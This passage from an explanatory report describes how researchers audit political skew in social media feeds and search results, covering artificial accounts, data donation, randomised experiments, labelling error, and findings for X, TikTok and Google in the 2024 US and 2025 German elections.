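Data collected from volunteers does not show why they saw particular posts. If conservatives' feeds contain mostly conservative posts, the ranking may have put them there, or the users may have followed conservative accounts. Volunteers also differ from other users. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) warns that the more clearly researchers explain a tracking plug-in, the fewer privacy-conscious people may agree to install it. *Examining (Political) Content Consumption on Facebook Through Data Donation* (2024) cites evidence that people are more likely to take part if they trust the research team and distrust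 Facebook. If one party's supporters trust universities less, the sample will lean towards the other party.

Most people decline to donate their data. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (Yang, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,590 TikTok users and invited them all to donate data. Only 187 took part, and 107 donations were usable. Each donor received $5 for a viewing history and up to $16 in total, and TikTok supplied only the last 180 days of data.

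### Public engagement counts

Anyone can collect the view, like and repost counts that a platform displays, without training accounts or recruiting volunteers. Andrejevic and Graham (2024) used such counts in *Tech billionaire Elon Musk’s social media posts have had a ‘sudden boost’* to look for a change in how X treated its owner's posts. They compared his posts with more than 56,000 from Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning accounts, according to The Independent. Graham reports that after 13 July 2024, views of Musk's posts rose by 138%, reposts by 238% and likes by 186%.

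But 13 July was also the day on which a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump and Musk endorsed him. A view count combines two quantities:

views = people using the platform × share of them who are shown the post

If a million people open X and 10% of them are shown a post, it gets 100,000 views. It gets 200,000 if X raises the share to 20%, or if two million people open X that day and the share stays at 10%. The share can also rise without a change to the algorithm, because the algorithm shows a post to more people when it predicts more likes and replies.

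Comparing Musk with other accounts controls for a general rise in traffic, but not for a surge of interest in Musk. The figures are consistent with such a surge, because reposts grew faster than views, making each view about 42% more likely to lead to a repost. A more enthusiastic audience could explain this, but so could an algorithm that began showing the posts to more sympathetic users. To separate the two, researchers would need to know what X showed to accounts whose behaviour stayed the same before and after 13 July.

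### Repeated queries

Researchers audit search engines by entering the same queries many times and recording the order of the results. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube that included its search results, used each automated browser only once so earlier searches could not affect later ones. It ran the browsers on computers in Kyrgyzstan, the country it was studying, because location can change what a site shows. The same approach works for feeds that are identical for everyone. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* queried Reddit's public r/popular feed for 11 months without using accounts.

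Repeated queries are cheap to run and easy to reproduce, and they show what someone without a search history would see. The main confounder is the choice of queries. If supporters of two parties phrase a question differently, a researcher's neutral wording may produce results that neither group normally sees.

### Experiments with volunteers

A randomised experiment assigns consenting users to different rankings by chance. The groups then have similar tastes on average, so a later difference between them should come from the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues used this method to compare X's algorithmic and chronological feeds.

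Researchers can also run such experiments without the platform's help. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that intercepted the top 30 to 50 items on Facebook, Reddit and X and sent them to the researchers' server. The server could reorder, remove or add posts before the user saw them. For six months, 9,386 people used either the platforms' normal rankings or one of five alternatives.

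Random assignment does not make the volunteers typical, and it fails if more people drop out of one group than another. Stray and colleagues found no difference in dropout between groups, although only 53% of participants completed a later survey. Their sample leaned Democratic (62%), and the extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants' phones still showed the normal feeds. Recruitment cost more than $400,000 and required contacting over 250,000 people, 3.7% of whom ended up in the study.

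### An audit step by step

An audit with artificial accounts involves six steps, and a mistake in an early one is hard to repair later.

1. Choose the baseline and write down what would count as bias. Meßmer and Degeling recommend turning a broad worry into a scenario that names who is affected, how, and by which part of the platform. X's main feed includes posts from accounts the user does not follow, and these have no chronological version to compare with. Ye and colleagues therefore used their balanced accounts as the baseline. This reveals differences between left-leaning and right-leaning users, but if X boosted one party in everybody's feed, the boost would appear in the baseline too and cancel out.
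2. Fix the accounts and their behaviour, and create several copies of each. Mosnar and colleagues ran pairs of accounts that behaved identically, and the hashtags on their videos overlapped by only about 10%. A single left-leaning account and a single right-leaning one would therefore differ a great deal by chance. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026), an audit of TikTok advertising, duplicated every account for this reason.
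3. Collect from all groups at the same time, and record each post's position. If the platform changes its algorithm halfway through, the change then reaches every group, although the result will mix two versions of the ranking.
4. Label the political leaning of the posts, preferably without knowing which account saw them.
5. Compare the groups with each other and with the baseline, treating each account as one observation.
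6. Repeat the audit. A study from about three years earlier had found that following a creator affected TikTok's recommendations most. When Mosnar and colleagues repeated the test in early 2025, viewing time mattered more. The page's underlying code also changed several times during their study, which forced them to rewrite their software.

### Labelling errors

Suppose a feed contains 500 posts from side A and 500 from side B, and the labelling marks 10% of A's posts as B's and 5% of B's posts as A's. It correctly assigns 450 posts to A and wrongly adds 25 of B's. The audit reports 475 posts for A and 525 for B, or 47.5% to 52.5%, although the feed is evenly split. Collecting more posts does not help, because the errors keep favouring B. In general:

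measured share of A = true share of A × 0.90 + true share of B × 0.05

An auditor who knows both error rates can calculate the true share: (0.475 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85 = 0.50. Comparing two feeds also removes much of the error. If A truly has 60% of the ranked feed and 50% of the chronological feed, the audit measures 56% and 47.5%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8.5 but keeps its direction, as long as the error rates are the same in both feeds.

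A single accuracy figure is not enough to make this correction. On a feed split evenly between sides A and B, labels that are 95% accurate could be wrong for 5% of each side's posts, in which case the feed would still measure 50–50. They could also be wrong for 10% of A's posts and none of B's, in which case it would measure 45% A and 55% B.

Many researchers rely on published ratings of news outlets, such as those by AllSides and Media Bias/Fact Check. Ye and colleagues used AllSides to decide which outlets their accounts should follow, and *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) used Media Bias/Fact Check to choose the articles its accounts read. These ratings take little work to use, and others can check them. But they apply to a whole outlet, so a conservative newspaper's football report counts as conservative, and they do not cover ordinary users' posts.

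Language models can label each post separately. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* used one after existing classifiers performed poorly on posts from the 2024 election, and checked the model's labels against 200 assigned by people. People can also label everything, as in *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), an audit of YouTube's news recommendations during the 2022 French presidential campaign, but this becomes impractical with tens of thousands of videos. Platforms have their own labels too, but Wengeler and colleagues classified some content as political that TikTok did not, and TikTok does not disclose its criteria.

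### Why more posts may not mean more evidence

Twelve accounts that each record 500 posts produce 6,000 posts, but not 6,000 independent observations. An account's early activity affects everything it sees later, so its posts resemble one another. Statisticians estimate how many independent posts would carry the same information:

effective number = total posts ÷ [1 + (posts per account − 1) × r]

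Here r measures how alike the posts in one account's feed are, from 0 (no more alike than posts from different accounts) to 1 (identical). With r at 0.1, the 6,000 posts give only as much information as about 118 independent posts. The margin of error for an evenly split feed is then about 9 percentage points, whereas treating all 6,000 posts as independent would give 1.3. Recording ten times as many posts per account raises the equivalent number of independent posts only to 120, while doubling the number of accounts doubles it.

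The audit of X with AI agents used 1,120 accounts that shared 14 personas, each with its own demographic profile and political outlook. To calculate the uncertainty, the researchers repeatedly drew personas at random and kept all of a persona's posts together, so the 200,000 recorded exposures counted as 14 clusters. With so few clusters, the resulting margins of error are approximate.

### A current design: the 2026 TikTok drift audit

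Researchers now combine these techniques. For example, *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, March 2026) studied drift, a gradual change in the kinds of videos a feed contains. The researchers ran 68 accounts with US locations and recorded more than 80,000 different videos. The topics were US politics, vaccines, climate change and the claim that the earth is flat, with cooking as a neutral comparison.

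The researchers trained each account by searching for phrases such as "Donald Trump achievements" or "Donald Trump controversies" and watching 25 matching videos. After a day's pause, the account spent up to an hour a day on TikTok's main feed, usually for 15 days. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to check each video's description and transcript. If the video matched the account's topic and side, the account watched it to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. It skipped most other videos after a second or two.

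There were three groups of accounts:

- Thirty-two accounts trained on cooking and one of the disputed topics. Cooking soon dominated their feeds, and only those interested in US politics still saw a small number of videos on the disputed topic.
- Thirty-two accounts trained only on a disputed topic, although they also watched any cooking videos that appeared. The eight accounts for each topic together saw 5,117 videos on US politics, 735 on the flat earth, 126 on vaccines and 6 on climate change.
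- Four accounts trained on both sides of US politics, which ran for nine days in January 2026.

Popularity does not fully explain the differences between topics, since hashtags about vaccines were almost as popular as those about US politics. A policy against misinformation does not fully explain them either, because half of the climate accounts looked for videos that supported climate science.

Accounts trained on one side of US politics mostly saw videos from that side, and the audit found no significant difference between left and right. But for the four accounts trained on both sides, left-leaning videos made up about 85% of the political videos they saw at first and about 90% by the end. An earlier audit, from the 2024 presidential race, found a Republican skew on TikTok.

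Pecher and colleagues report a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻²² for this lean, which would practically rule out chance. But four accounts are too few to justify such a small value. If each counted as one observation and all four leaned left, a simple sign test would give a p-value of 0.125, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. They must have treated repeated measurements of the same accounts as independent.

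The labels are also open to question. The instructions to GPT-4.1 assigned "anything related to Trump" to the right and offered no neutral category. The model identified the side correctly in 94% of cases, but the test used only 50 political videos, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 17%. The model also chose what the accounts watched, so its mistakes could affect the feed as well as the measurement. Still, errors of this size could not make an evenly split feed look 85% left-leaning.

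The lean in these four feeds was therefore probably real, but TikTok's ranking may not have caused it. The audit had no count of the political videos available on TikTok that month, and the researchers suggest that events in the United States may have made videos critical of Trump more common or more popular.

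## What have tests of social media feeds found?

Since 2022, several tests of Twitter, X and TikTok have found that their feeds gave right-leaning content more exposure than it had in the researchers' baseline. Others found no general skew or a skew to the left. The results differ partly because the researchers chose different baselines, and some of the skews depend heavily on a few prominent accounts. The most direct evidence on whether a skewed feed changes people's opinions comes from an experiment with almost 5,000 X users.

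### Twitter's own test

When Twitter introduced its algorithmic feed in 2016, it kept a random group of users on the chronological feed. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues at the company used this group in a 2022 study of posts by elected politicians. They measured how much more likely a party's posts were to be seen in the algorithmic feed:

amplification = (chance of seeing the posts in the algorithmic feed ÷ chance in the chronological feed − 1) × 100%

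If 10% of users see a party's posts in the chronological feed and 12% see them in the algorithmic feed, the amplification is 20%.

*A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) describes a study in which Twitter's algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of the seven countries studied. Users were randomly assigned to feeds, so their own preferences cannot explain the difference. But the same study found no significant link between individual politicians' party and how much the algorithm amplified them, according to *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*. Both results could be true if the algorithm greatly amplified a few right-wing politicians, which would raise their party's total even if its typical member gained nothing.

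### X during the 2024 US election

Ye and colleagues found the clearest skew in the 30 audit accounts that followed nobody. Among the 20 authors X showed these accounts most, right-leaning authors received 30% of the exposure and left-leaning authors 13%. The gap narrowed to 35% against 22% among the top 50 authors and 31% against 21% among the top 100. These figures show a skew relative to equal shares. The researchers did not count how many posts each side published on X, so the gap could be different if measured against each side's share of posts.

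Accounts that followed both sides got a roughly even mix of left and right from authors they did not follow. Accounts that followed only one side saw more of that side and less of the other. The authors who gained most in left-leaning feeds got 37% more exposure there than in balanced feeds. The equivalent figure for right-leaning feeds was 30%, so the left did no worse than the right on this measure.

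*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* found a right-leaning skew in the feeds of both left- and right-leaning users, which seems to contradict this. The audit, which started on election day, found no significant overall gain for left-leaning posts, and right-leaning users saw fewer of them.

The two audits used different baselines. In the audit with AI-run accounts, researchers compared each account's algorithmic feed with its own chronological feed, while Ye and colleagues compared partisan accounts with balanced ones. If X boosted the right in every feed, the boost would show up in the first comparison but largely cancel out in the second. X may therefore have personalised feeds by political leaning and also favoured the right in all of them.

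*Political Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems*, Democracy Reporting International's review of tests from the US and German elections, describes a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found a similar pattern. The newspaper's artificial accounts showed an interest only in subjects such as cooking, crafts and sport, but X soon showed them posts that promoted Donald Trump or questioned the integrity of the election.

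### TikTok during the 2024 US election

*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 experiments with artificial accounts over 27 weeks. Every week the team set up 21 new accounts on phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. On the first day, most accounts watched up to 400 videos from channels aligned with one party, while a few in Georgia watched none. For the next six days, each account watched whatever TikTok's main feed showed. The team attempted 567 experiments and discarded those that failed or that TikTok cut short.

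The accounts watched more than 280,000 recommended videos. Three language models classified the quarter or so that had English transcripts, and the researchers used the majority classification for each video. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did from theirs (11.8% in a 2025 preprint). Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side than Republican accounts did.

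These figures appear to be percentage points. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the team's own write-up, reports that Democratic accounts saw anti-Democratic videos 14.2% of the time, while Republican accounts saw anti-Republican videos 5.8% of the time. So the videos that crossed party lines were mostly attacks, and Democratic accounts saw more of them. Democratic accounts saw the other side's videos mainly on immigration, crime and foreign policy, while Republican accounts saw them mainly on abortion.

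TikTok's recommendations of videos from prominent channels also crossed party lines unevenly. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* found that 27% of recommendations of videos from Trump's official channel went to Democratic accounts, while 15% of recommendations of videos from Kamala Harris's channel went to Republican accounts.

The researchers matched the Republican and Democratic channels used to train the accounts by followers and likes, but the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators and the Democratic ones to officeholders. TikTok's algorithm may therefore have treated one group of accounts as fans of influencers and the other as fans of politicians. If influencers' videos are easier to recommend, some of the 11.5-point gap could reflect this difference rather than party.

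Real users' viewing histories also show differences in political content, but not their cause. NYU's *What's in your TikTok feed?* describes a *Washington Post* analysis in which men were 12.5% more likely to see Trump videos, while women saw more about Harris. Damon McCoy, whose project supplied data for the analysis, said it was "one of those big questions" how much algorithms drive what people see and how much it reflects what they want.

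### Germany's 2025 election

Elon Musk publicly backed the far-right AfD before Germany's federal election in February 2025. Democracy Reporting International summarises five tests, including its own, of whether feeds favoured the party.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism, trained 13 TikTok accounts with different political leanings. On nine of them, the first party-political content was about the AfD. This AfD content came almost entirely from fan pages, whereas the first posts about other parties usually came from official accounts. Wengeler and colleagues add that less than 30% of the content shown to the ISD accounts was political, and most of the rest was entertainment.

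How surprising nine out of 13 is depends on how much AfD material was available. If it made up a quarter of the political videos on TikTok and each account's first political video were a random draw, nine or more accounts would get an AfD video first in about one in a thousand such tests. If it made up half, this would happen about 13% of the time. The test did not establish the true share, but AfD accounts posted more videos than other parties' accounts did, and fan pages added to the supply.

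Global Witness, a campaign organisation, simulated users who engaged equally with posts from the AfD, the conservative CDU, the centre-left SPD and the Greens. It found that TikTok and X both recommended a disproportionate amount of AfD content. The simulated users' own preferences can't explain this result, but differences in how much content was available about each party, or in how much other users engaged with it, might.

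Democracy Reporting International ran five accounts on TikTok and Instagram in the last five days of the campaign and collected 1,000 videos. TikTok recommended political videos more often than Instagram and matched them more closely to each account's leaning. When either platform recommended videos that clashed with an account's presumed views, they were often from the extreme right. Five accounts are too few to rank the two platforms firmly, but the wider review also found the skew strongest on X, visible on TikTok and weak on Instagram.

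Two tests on X found no general boost for the AfD. AlgorithmWatch and the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which both study online platforms, found that engagement with posts by Alice Weidel, the AfD's co-leader, rose sharply after her exchanges with Musk. Much of the increase came from English-language accounts, few of which could have belonged to German voters. The rest of the party saw no comparable rise, and the researchers found no evidence that X systematically suppressed the AfD's opponents. A team at the Technical University of Dresden also found that Musk's attention raised Weidel's reach but not that of other AfD politicians.

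These results do not refute Global Witness, because they measure engagement with politicians' posts rather than what appears in a neutral user's feed. An unusually popular fan page could fill new users' feeds while most AfD politicians gained no engagement. But the results do weaken the claim that Musk's support lifted the whole party. Prama and colleagues found that average engagement with AfD posts doubled, but a very large gain for one leader can double a party's average.

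### Left-leaning skews and TikTok's new owners

A 2023 study by the team that audited TikTok found that YouTube's political recommendations in the United States leaned left. The team used a similar method on both platforms and found opposite skews, which is some evidence that the method does not simply produce right-leaning results. The difference also means that a finding about TikTok or X may not hold for another platform.

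TikTok may have changed since 2024. Its Chinese parent, ByteDance, has handed control of the US business to investors whom Masnick, Bode and Gellis, of the technology site Techdirt, describe as friends of President Trump. ByteDance kept a 19.9% stake, and users still have the same app. If the new owners have tilted the feed towards Trump, a test in 2026 might detect it. Pecher and colleagues found left-leaning feeds instead, but they recorded them in January 2026, the month of the sale, which is too early to judge the new owners.

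A later test, *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, found no detectable difference. It recorded the public view counts of 2,753 videos every hour from 3 to 28 April 2026. The comparison on Trump included 17 accounts on one side and 14 on the other. It divided each video's views by the account's followers, then compared every pro-Trump account with every anti-Trump account.

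The pro-Trump account had the greater reach in about 54% of these pairs, close to the 50% expected if both sides had equal reach. With so few accounts, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 33% to 75%. Very heavy suppression of either side is therefore unlikely, but a moderate skew is possible. The result is also weak evidence about the US feed in particular, because TikTok's public counts include views from around the world.

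### An experiment on X

While the audits describe what feeds show, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that content affects people. The researchers ran a randomised experiment in the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation. The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. Before the experiment, 76% of them used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 85% said they had mostly or always used the assigned feed.

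Several hundred participants also installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. The table shows the share of posts in several overlapping categories.

| | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Posts by political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts by news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
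| Posts by entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |

The algorithm promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones for Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. Yet these participants saw almost twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones in the algorithmic feed. X therefore appears to favour liberals if its algorithmic feed is compared with an equal split, but conservatives if it is compared with the chronological feed.

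News organisations' share of posts fell by more than half. Liberal outlets fell from 8.5% of posts to 3.7%, and conservative outlets from 3.2% to 1.3%. The proportional losses were similar, but liberal outlets lost more posts because they started with more. Demoting news without regard to politics could produce this result.

The effect on opinions depended on which feed people had used before. Each pair of columns in the next table compares people who kept their old feed with people the researchers moved to the other one.

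| | Chronological users who stayed | Chronological users who switched | Algorithmic users who stayed | Algorithmic users who switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| No positive view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

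People who moved to the algorithmic feed became more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans considered important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favorably.

These effects are modest and imprecise. The 5.5-point shift on the Trump investigations could plausibly be as small as 0.8 points or as large as 10.2. To guard against picking out chance results, Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. It moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, enough to take someone from the middle of the participants to about the 55th percentile. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of this shift, since Democrats' views hardly changed.

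The estimated effect on partisanship and affective polarisation (the gap between how warmly people feel about their own party and the other one) was almost exactly zero, and precise enough to rule out a sizeable effect. Party loyalty may be too settled to change in seven weeks, whereas many people probably had weaker views on a particular investigation or a foreign leader.

### Why switching the algorithm off changed nothing

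People who moved from the algorithmic to the chronological feed did not become more liberal. A small sample can't explain this, because about 3,800 participants started on the algorithmic feed, three times as many as started on the chronological one.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry mainly to the accounts that people follow. The algorithmic feed shows users posts from accounts they do not yet follow, including those of conservative activists, and some users then follow these accounts. Their posts then also appear in the chronological feed, so turning the algorithm off does not remove them.

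The researchers checked this by looking at the posts that participants' chronological feeds would have shown them at the end of the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (60%) higher for people whom the experiment had moved to the algorithmic feed. The groups had not differed in this way before the experiment.

The opinion figures also fit this explanation. After seven weeks, people new to the algorithmic feed gave answers close to those of people who had been using it all along. On Zelensky, for example, the figures were 40.9% and 41.0%. One would expect this if the feed has most of its effect early and the effect then lasts.

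But the experiment did not test this explanation directly, which would require turning the algorithm on and then off again for the same people. People who had chosen the chronological feed were also slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but the groups could differ in ways the survey did not measure, such as how much control they want over what they read. The data on followed accounts also covers only 556 of the participants who began on the chronological feed.

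### The Meta experiment and the question of votes

In the best-known earlier experiment, Andrew Guess and other academics worked with Meta during the 2020 US election to move consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. The change considerably altered the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but it had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes.

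The X experiment does not contradict this finding. Meta's users had spent years with the algorithm, so the study tested only what happens when someone switches it off. On X, switching it off had no effect either. If Meta's researchers had been able to recruit people who had never used the algorithmic feed, they might have found an effect. Facebook and Instagram could also differ from X in what their algorithms promote. And Facebook made dozens of temporary changes to its feed before the 2020 election, so the algorithm that the study switched off may not have been the usual one.

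Other experiments asked people to leave a platform entirely, which removes both the algorithm and the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite two on Facebook. In the first, leaving the platform in 2018 reduced political polarisation. In the second, leaving it during the 2020 election reduced participants' self-reported votes for Trump relative to the Democratic candidate, but the result did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Some later experiments also reduced hostility between parties by re-ranking feeds.

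Of this research, the 2020 result comes closest to measuring an effect on votes, but it concerns Facebook as a whole, not a skew in its ranking. The X experiment did not affect which party people identified with. Changed views on immigration or the Trump investigations could influence how someone votes, but the experiment took place more than a year before a presidential election, so participants could not yet vote in it. The audits used artificial accounts or public counts, so they contain no information about voters' decisions.

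### What could explain the skews?

Musk's politics cannot explain the whole skew on X. The test by Huszár and colleagues found that Twitter's algorithm amplified the right before Musk bought the company, and the 2023 experiment ended about ten months before he endorsed Trump. His later decisions could still have increased the skew, but comparing the results from before and after the purchase cannot show whether they did, because the tests used different baselines and kinds of accounts.

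On X, engagement is a more natural explanation. The posts the algorithm chose had almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, and the algorithm may have promoted conservative posts because they drew more reactions.

On TikTok, public measures of engagement explain much less. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* calculated how skewed the feed would be if TikTok recommended videos in proportion to their likes, comments, shares or other public counts. None of the 48 versions of this calculation, some of which favoured newer videos, produced a Republican skew as large as the real one, and most would have favoured Democrats. *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election* (2025) likewise found that Republican-leaning videos got more views, while Democratic-leaning ones got more likes, comments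 and shares.

The main gap in this test is viewing time, which TikTok does not publish. Mosnar and colleagues found that viewing time influenced TikTok's recommendations more than likes or follows did. People may watch an attack on their own party to the end without liking it, and TikTok would count that as interest. The researchers who ran the test estimate that a hidden measure would have to favour Republican videos 9.4 times as strongly as the public measures do to explain the whole skew. They consider this unlikely, but only TikTok has the data to check.

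Feeds may also skew toward a party because its supporters are more active. This is plausible in Germany, given the AfD's output. In the United States, the supply of content alone would not clearly produce a Republican skew. Of the channels that could be assigned to a party in the TikTok audit, 75 were Republican and 56 Democratic. The 50 largest Republican channels had about 30% more followers in total than the 50 largest Democratic ones, but the Democratic channels had published about 70% more videos and collected more likes.

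The team also tested whether Democrats were simply more interested in the other side's videos than Republicans were, using comments as a measure of interest. Of the comments on Republican-aligned videos, 10.3% leaned Democratic, while 13.4% of those on Democratic-aligned videos leaned Republican, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When the team controlled for these cross-party comments, a Democratic account was still 2.8 times as likely as a Republican one to receive a video from the opposing side.

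The TikTok researchers ruled out several innocent explanations for the skew, but they say they cannot tell whether it came from deliberate design, from how the system responded to the available content, or from both. *A Code-Level Audit of X* argues that an audit of outputs is much more informative when researchers can combine it with the platform's code. They could then trace a skew to the pool of candidate posts, the weights, the treatment of paying accounts or content that the company selects for promotion.

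## Are search results and AI answers politically skewed?

Audits of search engines differ on which side the results favour, mainly because they count different things. In the United States, recent audits that score news outlets have found more left-leaning than right-leaning outlets in the results, while an audit that counted the parties and issues in headlines found a lean to the right. Google appears to show Republicans and Democrats fairly similar news, and the two groups differ more in what they click. Tests of AI answers also conflict, although a 2025 Dutch test of AI voting advice found an obvious distortion.

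### Scoring a page of results

Researchers can score a result by the site's audience, by the text of the page or by the judgement of human raters, according to *Evaluation Metrics for Measuring Bias in Search Engine Results* (2022). Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search*, built a widely used audience score from the links that registered Republicans and Democrats shared on Twitter. In simplified form:

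site score = (R − D) ÷ (R + D)

R is the share of Republicans who linked to the site, and D is the share of Democrats who did. If 2% of Republicans and 1% of Democrats linked to it, the site scores +0.33. Scores range from −1 for a site that only Democrats linked to, to +1 for a site that only Republicans linked to. The score for a whole page of results is an average that gives more weight to higher positions.

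A site that scores 0 has a balanced audience, but its articles may not be balanced. *Curation Bubbles* (Green, McCabe and colleagues, 2025) found that a site can look moderate because Democrats share some of its stories and Republicans share others. Search engines return individual stories, so a page of results from "moderate" sites could still be one-sided.

The supply of pages can also skew search results, even if the search engine has no rule about politics. Techdirt's *Actual Research On Political Bias In Search Results Would Be Useful* (2018) describes an analysis in which left-wing news sites published more articles than right-wing ones and attracted more links. The extra articles would create input bias, and the links could add ranking bias because Google's ranking favors pages with more of them.

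### What Google shows and what people choose

The first large audits with real users are now mainly of historical interest. After Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017, Robertson and colleagues recruited 187 people to install a browser extension that saved their Google results. They found little evidence of a "filter bubble", in which personalisation shows people mostly their own side. The political lean of the results depended on the query and on the part of the page. Results near the bottom leaned further left than those near the top, so Google's ranking put the average page further to the right than it would be if every link counted equally.

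A larger study recorded what Google showed people during the 2018 and 2020 US elections, which results they clicked and which sites they visited, through Google or otherwise. The version published in *Nature* in 2023 covers 275 participants in 2018 and 418 in 2020, according to Northeastern University. The table shows the gap in average site score between strong Republicans and strong Democrats, as reported in the 2022 preprint by Robertson, Green and colleagues, *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*.

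| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News in Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News clicked in those results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All news visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The 2020 gap in what Google showed people was only slightly larger than the gap between the scores of the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*. Differences in what people searched for explained part of it. Strong Republicans saw slightly more right-leaning news than independents in 2020, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for their queries.

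These figures are good evidence against strong personalisation by party. They do not show whether Google favours one side in everybody's results.

*Searching for Elected Officials* (Wan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) audited search results without involving users. During the last four months of 2020, the study collected 20.1 million pages of results from daily searches for the names of members of the US House of Representatives. The partisanship of the results did not differ significantly between Democratic and Republican members. Seven sites, including Twitter and Wikipedia, supplied 64% of all results, and Google generally placed politicians' own pages above news coverage.

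### Audits of the 2024 elections

For *Search engines in polarized media environment* (2025), Makhortykh, Rorhbach and colleagues collected 305,901 results from Google and Bing between June and November 2024. They classified the news outlets using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. About half leaned left, while between 15% and 35% leaned right, depending on the search. Fox News was the only right-leaning outlet among the ten most common.

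Query wording clearly affected which outlets appeared. In the monthly searches on Bing, left-leaning outlets made up 61% of news sources for queries about Democratic candidates and 53% for queries about Republican ones. On Google, searching for a Republican instead of using a neutral query roughly tripled the odds of a right-leaning outlet appearing in the news box. The searcher's location hardly mattered. But another audit, *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025), found that right-leaning queries returned more left-leaning sources, so the effect of wording may depend on the kind of query. It also found that Bing and DuckDuckGo returned more right-leaning sources than Google.

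Makhortykh and colleagues did not analyse what the articles said about either candidate, so the majority of left-leaning outlets does not show that Google favoured Kamala Harris. They suggest that search engines may have demoted prominent right-leaning outlets as unreliable after controversies over their coverage of the 2020 election. Whether that would be bias depends on whether the judgement was fair.

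By counting names and issues instead of outlets, Damião and colleagues found that Google overrepresented Europe's radical right and gave a lot of space to issues that matter more to Republicans. Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo also overrepresented the radical right in Europe, so Google's algorithm alone cannot be the cause. In the United States, the other three search engines leaned slightly towards Democratic priorities.

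Audits that classify news outlets and audits that count which parties appear can both be right. If a left-leaning newspaper attacks a radical-right party, the first kind counts the article for the left, while the second counts it for the right because the party gained visibility. Damião and colleagues did not score tone, but they cite evidence that visibility influences votes even when coverage is negative. An audit that recorded the outlet, subject and tone of each result would come closer to showing who benefits.

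### Can the order of results change votes?

In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published experiments in which undecided voters used a mock search engine that listed pages favouring one candidate first. They called the resulting change in preferences the search engine manipulation effect and estimated that it could occur in around 20% of undecided voters.

Epstein and Li (2024) repeated the design in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, with 1,137 US residents and topics such as fracking and the dangers of AI. Participants read short summaries of both sides, gave their opinion, searched for up to 15 minutes and gave their opinion again. Opinions moved towards the side the search ranking favoured.

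Similar experiments in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* tested repeated searches. After one biased search, the number of people intending to vote for the favoured candidate rose by 14.3%, and after three it had risen by 22.6%. These percentages are relative to the candidate's original number of supporters, so they are larger than the change in vote share. If 100 of 200 participants supported the candidate at first, a 22.6% increase would bring the total to about 123, raising the candidate's share from 50% to 61%.

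An effect of this size would still decide almost any election, but it is unlikely outside the laboratory. *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation* (2026) notes that other researchers have questioned the effect's strength, and the design of the experiments also gives reasons for doubt. Epstein and Li excluded people with strong opinions on the topic. Participants spent a few minutes with a deliberately one-sided ranking and little other information, whereas voters hear about candidates for months from friends, news and campaigns. Audits of Google have not found rankings that uniformly favour one candidate. Much of the evidence comes from Epstein and his collaborators, so independent replications would be more convincing than further experiments by the same group.

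The experiments do support a narrower conclusion, that the order of results can influence people who know little about a subject and have no firm view. This effect may matter most in local races and referendums on unfamiliar questions.

### When one answer replaces the list

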